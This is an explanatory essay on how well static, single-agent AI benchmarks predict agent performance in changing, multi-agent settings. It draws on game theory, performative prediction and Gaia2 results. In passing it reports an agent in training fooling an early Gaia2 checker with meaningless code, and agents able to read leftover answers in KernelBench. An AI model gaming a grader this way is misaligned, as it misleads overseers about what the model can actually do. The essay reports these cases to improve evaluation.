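# Static, single-agent AI benchmarks and how well they predict performance in changing, multi-agent settings

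## What static, single-agent benchmarks are and what they leave out

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use the scores to compare models and track progress. Many early benchmarks for language models consisted of questions with known answers. Newer ones often test agents. An agent is anything that observes a setting and acts in it to reach a goal, including a person or a simple program, but in AI testing the term usually means a language model that can run commands, click through websites or edit files over many steps.

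In most well-known agent benchmarks, the setting changes only when the tested agent acts, and the agent is alone in it. Much of the work that companies want AI systems to do takes place in settings that change on their own and include customers, colleagues, rivals and other AI systems. Whether scores on these benchmarks predict performance in such settings is a question of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test.

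### How a benchmark run works

An agent benchmark consists mainly of instructions, a starting state, tools and a scoring program. Scoring is harder than in a multiple-choice test, where a program only compares one letter with another. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent works through a whole task, and the program has to score the outcome, which may be a written answer, a piece of code or an edited file.

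SWE-bench, for example, is a widely used test of programming ability. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They kept 2,294, each of which had resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

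One task in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue concerns a login function that queries the database even when it has received no username. The run begins from a snapshot, a saved copy of the code repository from before a human programmer fixed the problem. (Other benchmarks use snapshots of websites or whole computers. In each case, the testers restore the copy before every run.) The agent reads the issue and searches the repository for the relevant function. Such repositories hold about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code on average. The agent then edits the function and submits the edit as a patch. The human fix added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.

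The agent sees neither the human fix nor the tests. When it finishes, the scoring program applies its patch to the snapshot and runs the tests that failed on the old code, along with regression tests, which check that everything else still works. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually called pass@1 when the agent gets one attempt per task. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had vetted, was 80.9%. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists successor benchmarks that cover other programming languages, issues with images, and longer tasks.

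During a SWE-bench run, the repository changes only when the agent edits it. No colleague merges a conflicting change, and the person who reported the issue cannot answer questions or change the request. A patch that takes an hour earns the same score as one that takes a minute. SWE-bench builds these single-agent tasks from issues and pull requests. Those come out of human collaboration, often with long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

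### Static and dynamic, single-agent and multi-agent

The standard vocabulary comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An environment is dynamic for an agent if it can change while the agent is deliberating, and static if it cannot. In a dynamic environment, an agent that has not yet decided has in effect decided to do nothing. An environment is "semidynamic" if it does not change during deliberation but the agent's score depends on the time taken. The textbook's example is chess with a clock.

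Distinguishing single-agent from multi-agent environments takes more judgement. A taxi driver could treat another car as an agent or as an object that obeys the laws of physics. Russell and Norvig would call the car an agent if its behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose fulfilment depends on what the taxi does. A chess opponent meets this condition, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Other drivers also meet it, since they share an interest in avoiding collisions but compete for parking spaces.

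The two properties vary independently, as some of the textbook's own examples show:

| | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Crossword puzzle | Poker, backgammon |
| Dynamic | Controlling a refinery | Driving a taxi |

How a task is classified can depend on how someone chooses to define it. The textbook lists medical diagnosis as single-agent because it isn't useful to treat a disease as an agent, but adds that a diagnostic system may also have to deal with uncooperative patients and sceptical staff. Benchmark builders make the same kind of choice when they decide what to include in a task.

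A slightly wider definition is useful for benchmarks, because a website can also change between the day of the test and the day of use. An environment is static if it changes in ways that matter to the task only when the tested agent acts, and dynamic if such changes also happen when the agent does nothing. In a single-agent benchmark, no other agent responds to, helps, hinders or competes with the tested agent.

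Researchers use "static" in different ways. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for stored pages on which an agent can take only one step. It classes WebArena, which consists of working copies of several kinds of website, and OSWorld, which runs on virtual desktop computers, as "interactive". *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls both of them static. The two descriptions are compatible, since an environment can respond to everything an agent does and still never change on its own.

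### Two update rules

The difference can also be put as a pair of formulas. Each gives the next state of the environment:

Static, single-agent: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Dynamic, multi-agent: sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ, bₜ)

The state sₜ is everything about the environment that bears on the task before step t, such as the contents of an online shop's database, and sₜ₊₁ is the state after that step. The tested agent's action is aₜ, and the actions of all other agents are bₜ. Outside events during the step, such as a price change or an incoming email, are eₜ. The transition functions T and U take what is in the brackets and return the next state. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines its environment by a deterministic rule of the first type, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.

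The first formula allows the state to contain a running clock. A static environment must therefore also keep the relevant parts of its state unchanged when the agent does nothing, which is a permitted action in WebArena. An environment can be random and still static if its program produces random outcomes only when the agent acts.

Under the first rule, t counts the agent's actions, not seconds, so a model that thinks for an hour before it clicks finds the same page as a model that clicks immediately. Under the second rule, more events can happen during a longer step. An asynchronous environment is a simulated environment that works this way, with a clock that keeps running while the AI system is thinking.

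The other agents in bₜ may be reactive or non-reactive. Non-reactive agents follow a recording or a script and do the same thing whatever the tested agent does, which makes them hard to tell apart from outside events. Reactive agents respond to the tested agent, so its earlier choices affect what it faces later.

### Which benchmarks are static

Li and colleagues classify SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld, GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) and several other benchmarks as static. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion and extend it to most tests that include other parties. In τ-bench, for example, the agent handles requests from a simulated user, a language model that plays a customer, client or colleague. Although this adds a second agent, the test environment still doesn't change until the tested agent makes its next move.

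| Benchmark | Setting | Changes by itself? | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Snapshot of a code repository | No | None |
| WebArena | Self-hosted copies of websites | No | None |
| OSWorld | Virtual desktop computers | No | None |
| τ-bench | Customer service, e.g. for an airline | No | Simulated user |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | Only through the user's actions | Simulated user who can also change the environment |
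| Gaia2 | Simulated phone with email, calendar and other apps | Yes, on a running clock | In some scenarios, AI agents that operate the apps |

The builders of these tests know about the limitation. One of the clearest statements of it comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 software and research tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In Appendix B.2 they list five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones:

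- Scoring is automatic. This restricts the form a solution can take, and tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible value judgements.
- No task involves interaction with other autonomous agents. Other agents would probably make tasks harder, since the tested agent would have to coordinate with them in real time, predict their actions and think strategically.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
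- Few tasks punish a single mistake, whereas one blunder in a chess game can greatly reduce the chance of winning.
- Environments are typically static.

The items on this list are connected. Kwa and colleagues observe that competition can make tasks more punishing, so a test that leaves out rivals also leaves out some of the mistakes that would have serious consequences. To see whether such differences matter, they gave each task a messiness score, which counts how many of 16 features of untidy real work it has. Models did worse on messier tasks, but improved over time at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

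### Why builders freeze the environment

Two models take the same test only if both start from the same state. Zhou and colleagues hosted WebArena's websites themselves because live sites change without warning and show CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), which makes it unfair to compare systems tested at different times. Scripts return each WebArena site to a fixed initial state. Teams that test on live sites have to work around these problems. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project on computer-using agents, updated time-sensitive tasks, averaged three runs and repeated tasks on which a site had blocked the agent's browser session. *WebAnything* (2026) notes that live sites also make it difficult to set the initial state and to isolate agents, which matters for safety.

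Automatic grading also needs a correct answer that stays correct. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores, runs on simulated sites because product listings and review counts on real ones change too often to grade against. Even *LiveAgentBench* (2026), which draws its tasks from real users' cases, includes only questions whose answers do not change over time. Such a rule excludes tasks with changing answers before any model attempts them. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to clear leftover data between tasks, freeze the environment at release, and avoid relying on websites that are continually updated. Leftover data was a problem in KernelBench, a test of low-level programming that had left correct answers in a graphics processor's memory, where agents could read them.

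Time and expense also favor static benchmarks. The web changes slowly, so testing how agents cope with its changes would mean repeating experiments over long periods, which *TimeWarp* (2026) calls essentially impractical. Comparing agents with people is expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, and they say that their tasks rarely punish single mistakes partly because this kept the cost of those attempts down. On METR's main set of software tasks, people worked in the same environment as the agents. If that environment had kept changing, people who attempted a task on different days would have faced different versions of it, and their times would have been harder to compare.

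These are good reasons to control an environment, but a controlled environment can also change. A simulation can release its events on a schedule, as Gaia2 does. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses the live web and grades only the information the agent finally reports, with an AI judge that can handle answers that vary over time. It also commits to replacing tasks that stop working. *TimeWarp* is more doubtful about this approach, arguing that nobody has yet assessed how accurate such judges are across several realistic benchmarks.

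### Three kinds of gap, and two ways to measure them

The gap is the difference between how well a static, single-agent benchmark suggests models perform and how well they do perform in a dynamic or multi-agent setting. It can be in level, ranking or pace.

Suppose model A solves 80% of a set of tasks alone and model B solves 70%, but with a partner they solve 50% and 40%. Both scores fall by 30 points but the ranking stays the same, so a company that chose A based on the benchmark chose well. If A had fallen to 40% and B only to 60%, the company would have chosen the worse model for its purpose. A gap in pace appears across successive generations of models. For example, scores on the solo test might rise by 20 points a year while scores with a partner rise by 5, or by 25. METR found a gap in level on messier tasks but no visible gap in pace. Any of these gaps can also go in the opposite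 direction, for instance if a partner improves performance. Some comparisons can't show a gap in level because the two results have no common scale, as with the percentage of issues solved and a shop's profit.

The best evidence comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers run the same tasks with and without one feature, such as a running clock or a second agent. For teams, the natural control is a solo baseline, the score of one agent doing the team's whole job alone. In part of Gaia2, Froger and colleagues reran 160 scenarios with other AI agents placed between the tested agent and its apps. The same grading works for both versions because it checks only what the agent changes in the environment. But the tested agent also loses direct access to the apps' tools, so a lower score could come from that loss or from having to work through other agents.

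Uncontrolled comparisons set a benchmark score beside results from different tasks or from actual use, so many other factors can affect the results. Two of these, faulty tasks and memorized answers, affected SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not reliably solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, which can make models look worse than they are. It also found that GPT-5.2 could reproduce the two-line fix for a Django task from memory when given the task's number and a fragment of its description, which makes models look better. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation too, after a second audit in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If a model with a high score on either benchmark does poorly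 on a live software project, the changing code and the human colleagues are only two of the possible causes.

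## Why a score from a fixed, solitary test may not carry over

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks and no memorized answers yields only an average over the situations it contains. The average depends on a distribution, which is a list of possible situations with the frequency of each. In a dynamic, multi-agent setting, a situation includes a task x, the outside events e that happen during it, and the rules β by which the other agents behave. An agent's own rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. Its score is then:

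Score(π, D) = average success of π over situations (x, e, β) from distribution D

In a static, single-agent benchmark, e and β are empty. Deployment has a different distribution, D′. That difference alone is like any other mismatch between test and use, such as testing on Python and deploying on Java. But other agents can react to the agent being deployed, so D′ may depend on π. If it does, nobody can fully specify D′ without saying which agent is in use.

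### From one decision-maker to several

The usual mathematical model of a single agent is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. As Michael Littman explains in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), every such process has at least one policy that no other policy can beat from any starting state. We can therefore speak of a policy's value, V(π), without mentioning other agents.

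In a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game, each agent has its own actions and rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. Shapley introduced this model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. A Markov decision process is the special case in which only one agent has a choice of actions. In general, the value of a policy π, written V(π, β), depends on the behavior β of the other agents, and in many stochastic games no policy is best against every β.

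If the other agents' policies, β, never change, the game becomes a Markov decision process for the tested agent, because the others' behaviour is then part of the rule that produces the next state. A benchmark with one scripted opponent therefore measures V(π, β), the expected return of the tested agent's policy π, for a single β.

Game theorists often judge a policy by its result against the opponent it does worst against. In rock-paper-scissors, the best policy by this standard plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against any opponent. The standard gives each policy a single number, but it favours cautious policies over ones that win heavily against some opponents and lose heavily to others.

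Littman showed how much the opponent can matter in a simple football game on a grid of 20 squares. Two programs used Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and two used minimax-Q, a variant that prepares for the worst-case opponent. One of each pair trained against a player that moved randomly, and the other against a second learner of the same design. All four then played a random player, a player that followed simple hand-written rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger trained to beat them. The table shows the share of completed games each program won.

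| Program | Random player | Hand-written player | Own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against its own kind | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against its own kind | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

A test against only the random player would suggest that the four programs were equally good. The program that did best against the hand-written player had, by luck, learned a perfect defence against that player, but it lost every game to its challenger. Q-learning finds policies that always make the same move in the same position, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. These programs are far simpler than language models, so the percentages don't show how large the effect is today. But only the opponent differs between columns,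 so the opponent must be the cause of the change in ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents that negotiate with suppliers. Suppliers of type X are straightforward, and suppliers of type Y bluff. Agent A gets an acceptable deal 90% of the time with type X and 20% of the time with type Y. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time with both. If q is the share of suppliers who bluff, the success rates are:

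A: 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q

B: 0.6

Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time with suppliers that don't bluff and 20% of the time with those that do, while agent B succeeds 60% of the time with either. A test that contains only suppliers that don't bluff ranks A first by 30 points. In use, A falls short of its test score if any suppliers bluff, but it can still be the better choice. When 20% of suppliers bluff, for example, A succeeds 76% of the time. If q is the share of suppliers that bluff, the two agents are level when 0.9 − 0.7q = 0.6, which gives q = 3/7, or about 43%. Above that share, B is the better choice.

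Adding some bluffing suppliers to the test does not solve the problem, because a score from a test in which 20% of suppliers bluff is still misleading for a company whose suppliers include 60% who bluff. Separate scores for the two types of supplier would help more, because each company could then weight them to match its own mix. A company that knew nothing about its suppliers could apply the worst-case standard and choose B, whose lowest rate is 60%, compared with 20% for A.

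The share of suppliers who bluff, q, may also depend on which agent the company picks. Suppose 20% of suppliers bluff at first, but others notice that bluffing works on A. If the share rises to 60%, A's success rate drops from 76% to 48%. Bluffing gains nothing against B, so B's success rate would stay at 60%. A company that had measured q correctly before deployment would still have chosen A, even though B would do better once more suppliers bluffed.

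### When other people and systems react

Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected to a common way of predicting the effects of government policy. Economists fitted a model to past data and then simulated new policies with it. In simplified form, the model was:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy variables, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from the data. These numbers summarize how people save, invest and set prices. Those decisions depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on policy, so θ can change when policy does. Lucas therefore replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the policy in force.

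In one of his examples, producers supply more when prices are higher than they expected, partly because they cannot tell a general rise in prices from a rise in the price of their own goods. Past data may therefore show a stable link between inflation and output. But if a government permanently raises inflation to get more output, producers come to expect the higher inflation, and output returns to its old path. The model's accurate forecasts under the old policy were no evidence that it would forecast well under the new one. A benchmark score has the same weakness if releasing an agent changes how others behave.

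Lucas accepted that this problem affects short-term forecasts only occasionally. But he denied that people always adapt slowly, because an openly temporary income tax surcharge changes their spending habits at once. More than 25 years later, Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, noted that economists had made relatively little effort to test how much the critique matters in practice.

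Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a version of the idea for machine learning. In their main illustration, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is at a stable point if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces:

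θ* = the θ that minimizes average loss on D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on new data would return the same model. But a stable model may not be the best one, because a different model might do better on the distribution it produces.

A coin-flipping example from the same paper makes the distinction concrete. A signal, positive or negative, precedes each flip. Without feedback, the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a positive signal and 30% after a negative one. Now suppose that predictions influence the coin: for every 10 points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the real chance of heads rises by 2 points, and likewise in the other direction. Putting these numbers into the paper's formulas gives:

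| Model | Prediction after a positive signal | Real chance of heads | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on data without feedback | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Best in use | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model that performs best in use exaggerates how far the coin's odds are from 50%. This pushes the coin further from 50%, and the gain in predictability outweighs the error from being slightly wrong about the odds. The model that is best without feedback would have an error of 0.210 in a static test and a lower error in use. If the coin moved away from predictions by the same amount, that model's error in use would rise to 0.226. A static test can therefore be too pessimistic if reactions help the system, or too optimistic if they hinder it.

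Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that further retraining doesn't change, if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the distribution responds only mildly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to the best. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, which would not hold if rivals kept learning.

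### Contests with no single ranking

A leaderboard that gives each agent one number relies on relative skill being transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Elo ratings, which originated in chess, rely on this too, because the difference between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the board game Go in which Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of three pairings. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which judges positions, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, and the policy version beat Zen, another Go program, in every game. But Zen beat the value version in 60% of games.

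The paper separates such results into a transitive part and a cyclic part. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that i beats j, Elo ratings can reproduce the results exactly only if, for every three players,

log(pᵢⱼ/pⱼᵢ) + log(pⱼₖ/pₖⱼ) + log(pₖᵢ/pᵢₖ) = 0

Any nonzero value indicates a cycle, which a single number per player cannot represent. When Balduzzi and colleagues gave each of eight Go programs two extra numbers to capture cycles, the distance between predicted and actual win rates fell from 0.85 to 0.35.

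When agents beat one another in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), which one is best depends on the choice of opponents. Testers can raise an agent's Elo rating by adding copies of an opponent it beats. Nash averaging avoids this problem by weighting agents and tasks by the equilibrium of a game played on the results, so adding copies makes no difference. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may put all the weight on a few tasks, leaving the rest of the data unused.

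Cycles can also arise outside board games, when people compare agents on several criteria. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) proposes a method that allows for both cycles and differences in context. The method outperformed methods that allow for only one, both in comparing language models and in comparing five simulated drivers under 256 sets of priorities.

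Rankings can also change between solo and competitive play even when no models beat each other in a cycle. In *Orak* (2025), commercial models generally did better than open ones when playing the video game Street Fighter III alone, but an open model, Minitron-8B, came first in matches between models.

### The case for expecting scores to carry over

These arguments show only that a benchmark can mislead. One reason to think it usually doesn't is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. For pairs from different areas, such as mathematics and coding, the median was still 0.68. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, though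 some rankings reverse between areas.

The pattern also holds for tests that more closely resemble work. *One Capability or Many?* (Louis Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate professional work or involve many steps with tools, and two of these include simulated users. For each of these four, Zhu predicted scores from a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks, which accounted for 77% of the variation between models. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used a small selection of items from ordinary question, coding and reasoning tests to predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The average error was under 4 percentage points, and the predictions ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time.

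Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, but a company usually chooses between models of about the same age. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. After Zhu removes the time trend, that factor still accounts for 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%, and the uncertainty is large enough that the true fall could be zero.

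More seriously, the benchmarks mostly leave out the same things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and interprets this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The four agent benchmarks on which Song and colleagues predicted scores are all single-agent tests. In Zhu's analysis, τ²-bench, in which a simulated user can change the environment, was one of two outliers among the benchmarks.

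There is also some direct evidence against transfer. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) tested language models in a series of survival games and found that the results had a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. The paper suggests that static and dynamic abilities may be largely separate. But a noisy or unusual test would also correlate weakly with other tests, so the result needs support from controlled comparisons.

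Another argument for transfer is that many settings change slowly compared with the time a task takes. If a relevant change occurs in 1 run out of 100, and the other 99 match the test, the success rate can't differ from the test score by more than one percentage point. This argument is strongest for short tasks, because a 1% chance of a relevant change in any six minutes becomes about 87% over 20 hours. Weak reactions from others also do little to change the results. In the coin example, the three models become identical as the feedback approaches zero. One company's purchasing agent may have little effect on how suppliers behave, but we can't assume the same of a model that millions of people use.

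Other agents can also improve results. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time alone, and a colleague catches half of its failures in time for it to correct them, its success rate rises to 80%. A solo test would then understate how well the agent performs in use, though whether AI teammates provide such help has to be tested.

Finally, general ability may include the ability to adapt. Balduzzi and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the supplier example, A and B have fixed success rates, but a more capable agent might recognize a bluff after a few messages, change its approach, and do well with both types. The theory of stochastic games allows this, because a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. If the skills that raise solo scores also help an agent understand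 the situation it is in, those scores should predict performance among others too. But adaptation has a limit in pure contests, because an opponent may adapt just as well. In rock-paper-scissors, even a highly skilled player can only expect to break even against someone who chooses at random.

### What the two views predict

Both views allow a gap in level, since a harder test lowers scores even if it measures the same ability. They differ on whether to expect gaps in ranking and pace too. Scores may carry over better in settings where change is slow and nobody has a reason to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

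| Comparison | If solo scores are a poor guide | If solo scores are a good guide |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks with and without a clock or a second agent | Models lose very different amounts, and rankings change | Models lose similar amounts, or none, and rankings hold |
| Models released at about the same time | The leader on solo tests often loses its lead among others | The leader on solo tests usually keeps its lead |
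| The same model with different partners or opponents | Its rank depends on who they are | Its rank stays about the same |
| Successive generations of models | Solo scores rise faster than scores among others | Both rise together, or the gap shrinks |
| The same agent after months of use | Results shift as others adapt to it | Results stay close to the first measurements |
| Matches between many pairs of models | Cycles are common | One ranking predicts most results |

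## Environments that change while the agent is working

An AI agent decides what to do based on what it last observed. In an asynchronous environment, those observations may be out of date by the time it finishes thinking, and the longer it thinks, the more likely this is. For example, the flight it chose may have sold out, the booking deadline may have passed, or the customer may have written to change the destination.

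### How a good plan goes out of date

Suppose that events which would ruin a plan arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per minute. The chance that a plan survives t minutes of thought is exp(−λt). If an agent picks the right plan for the situation it observed with probability p, and ruined plans always fail, its success rate is:

S = p × exp(−λt)

Consider a fast policy that takes half a minute and is right 60% of the time, and a slow policy that takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time:

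| Ruinous events per minute (λ) | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (static test) | 60% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 7% |

The slow policy wins the static test by 30 points. The two policies do equally well when λ is about 0.09, or one ruinous event every 11 minutes, and the fast policy does better above that rate. If faster computers cut the slow policy's time to two and a half minutes, it would score 70% at λ = 0.1 and beat the fast policy again.

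This model assumes that the agent never notices when a change has ruined its plan. An agent that checked the environment again before acting could start over. At λ = 0.1, the slow policy would need about 1.6 attempts on average, or roughly eight minutes, to produce a plan that still fits the situation. That may be acceptable if there is no deadline.

When a task has a deadline, even a good answer is useless if it comes late. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports an extreme case with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It measured regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one available. The model's final decisions had an average regret of 0.277 without thinking and 0.037 with it. But the thinking took between 12.5 and 90.9 seconds, and only about two seconds remained before the deadline. All the better answers came too late, and a default choice took effect instead.

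### How Gaia2 works

Gaia2 tests agents on personal-assistant tasks while time keeps passing as they work. Froger and colleagues at Meta built it on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform for asynchronous simulations.

Each scenario takes place on a fictional person's simulated phone. The phone has 12 apps, such as email, a calendar, shopping and cabs, with 101 tools between them. Read tools look something up, and write tools change something, for example by sending an email. The apps' content totals between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the agent has to search for what it needs.

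The writer of a scenario schedules events on the phone. Some happen at a fixed time, and others depend on an earlier event, such as a reply that arrives a set time after the agent's message. By default, the agent gets notifications about new messages and cancelled cabs, but it has to check the shop to find out about new products.

The agent works in a loop in which it receives any waiting notifications, thinks, makes one tool call and sees the result. The time it takes to generate text counts on the phone's clock, so if a model takes 40 seconds to decide on a cab, anything scheduled for those 40 seconds happens before the order goes through. To stop server failures from distorting the results, the testers pause the simulation during each response and then move the clock forward by the generation time. When an agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps to the next event, so a scenario lasting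 hours can run in minutes.

A checker then compares the agent's write actions with the shortest list that would complete the task. Details such as an email's identification number must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is acceptable. The order of actions matters only where one depends on another, and there is no limit on how much the agent can look up. An attempt fails if any required action is missing. The checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. In training experiments, an agent learned to fool an early version of the checker by filling its answers with meaningless code, so the developers added a check on style.

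Some tasks also have a time limit. In one, the user asks the agent to message colleagues about who should order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. The checker accepts timed actions from 5 seconds before the correct time to 25 seconds after it. A model that takes 40 seconds per step can miss this window even if it chooses the right action.

Other researchers have checked that the simulation delivers events on schedule. *SCLATE* (2026) reran 50 scenarios on the original platform and on two versions of a new one. Every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of when it was due, and the order was the same each time.

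### What the models scored

Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, divided equally into five groups, or splits. Execution tasks need many write actions, and Search tasks need many lookups. Ambiguity tasks are impossible or unclear, so the agent should notice the problem and tell the user. Adaptability tasks require a change of plan after new information arrives, and Time tasks require actions at particular moments. Froger and colleagues also ran 160 of the scenarios in two altered versions, one with added noise and one with AI agents in charge of the apps, which brings the total to 1,120. Models attempted each scenario three times. The table gives pass@1 scores in percent for some of them:

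| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 |
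| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts. More reasoning raised its score on every split in the table except Time, where more reasoning lowered it. GPT-5 (high) completed none of the Time tasks in 480 attempts, while GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model, completed 5.8%.

More thinking doesn't always make an agent slower overall. With its thinking mode on, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, and it scored 8.5% on the Time split, compared with 8.1% with thinking off.

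### The same tasks without the delay

The Time scores alone don't show how much an agent's response time hurts its performance, because the tasks might also be harder. Froger and colleagues therefore reran the Time split in an "instant" mode, in which generating text takes no simulated time. Scheduled events still happen, and the agent still has to act at the right moments.

| Model | Clock runs during thinking | Thinking takes no time |
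|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

In this controlled comparison, the delay lowered both models' scores and reversed their ranking. GPT-5 lost 34.4 points and Sonnet lost 18.6. A company choosing by instant-mode scores would have picked GPT-5, which failed every task with the delay. The stale-plan model predicts this kind of reversal between a slow, accurate policy and a faster, less accurate one.

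Delay explains only part of the failures, since both models still failed most of the tasks when their thinking time didn't count. The delay also depends partly on how the model is run. The same model would score higher on faster hardware and lower if its provider were overloaded. The tasks are also unusually strict about time. They last no more than five minutes, whereas plenty of office work would be just as useful ten minutes later.

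The simple loop that allows only one tool call at a time may have caused part of the delay, but it was not the main obstacle, at least for GPT-5 (low) and Sonnet. When Froger and colleagues let agents make several calls at once, GPT-5 (low) finished Time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%.

### Why Adaptability and Noise say less

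GPT-5 (high) scored 69.2% on Execution and 40.4% on Adaptability. The two splits contain different tasks, so the 28.8-point difference can't be attributed to the changing environment alone.

Froger and colleagues describe an Adaptability task in which the agent schedules a call with Kaitlyn for the next morning and one with Adelaide for Friday. Adelaide then cancels and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday. The agent has to remove the outdated calendar entries, add the new one and ask Adelaide for another time. The changes make the task longer, and the scenario continues only if the checker approves the first half. An agent with a 69.2% chance of getting each half right would complete both 47.9% of the time, even if it had no special difficulty adapting. Adaptability scenarios also contain decoy events meant to mislead the agent.

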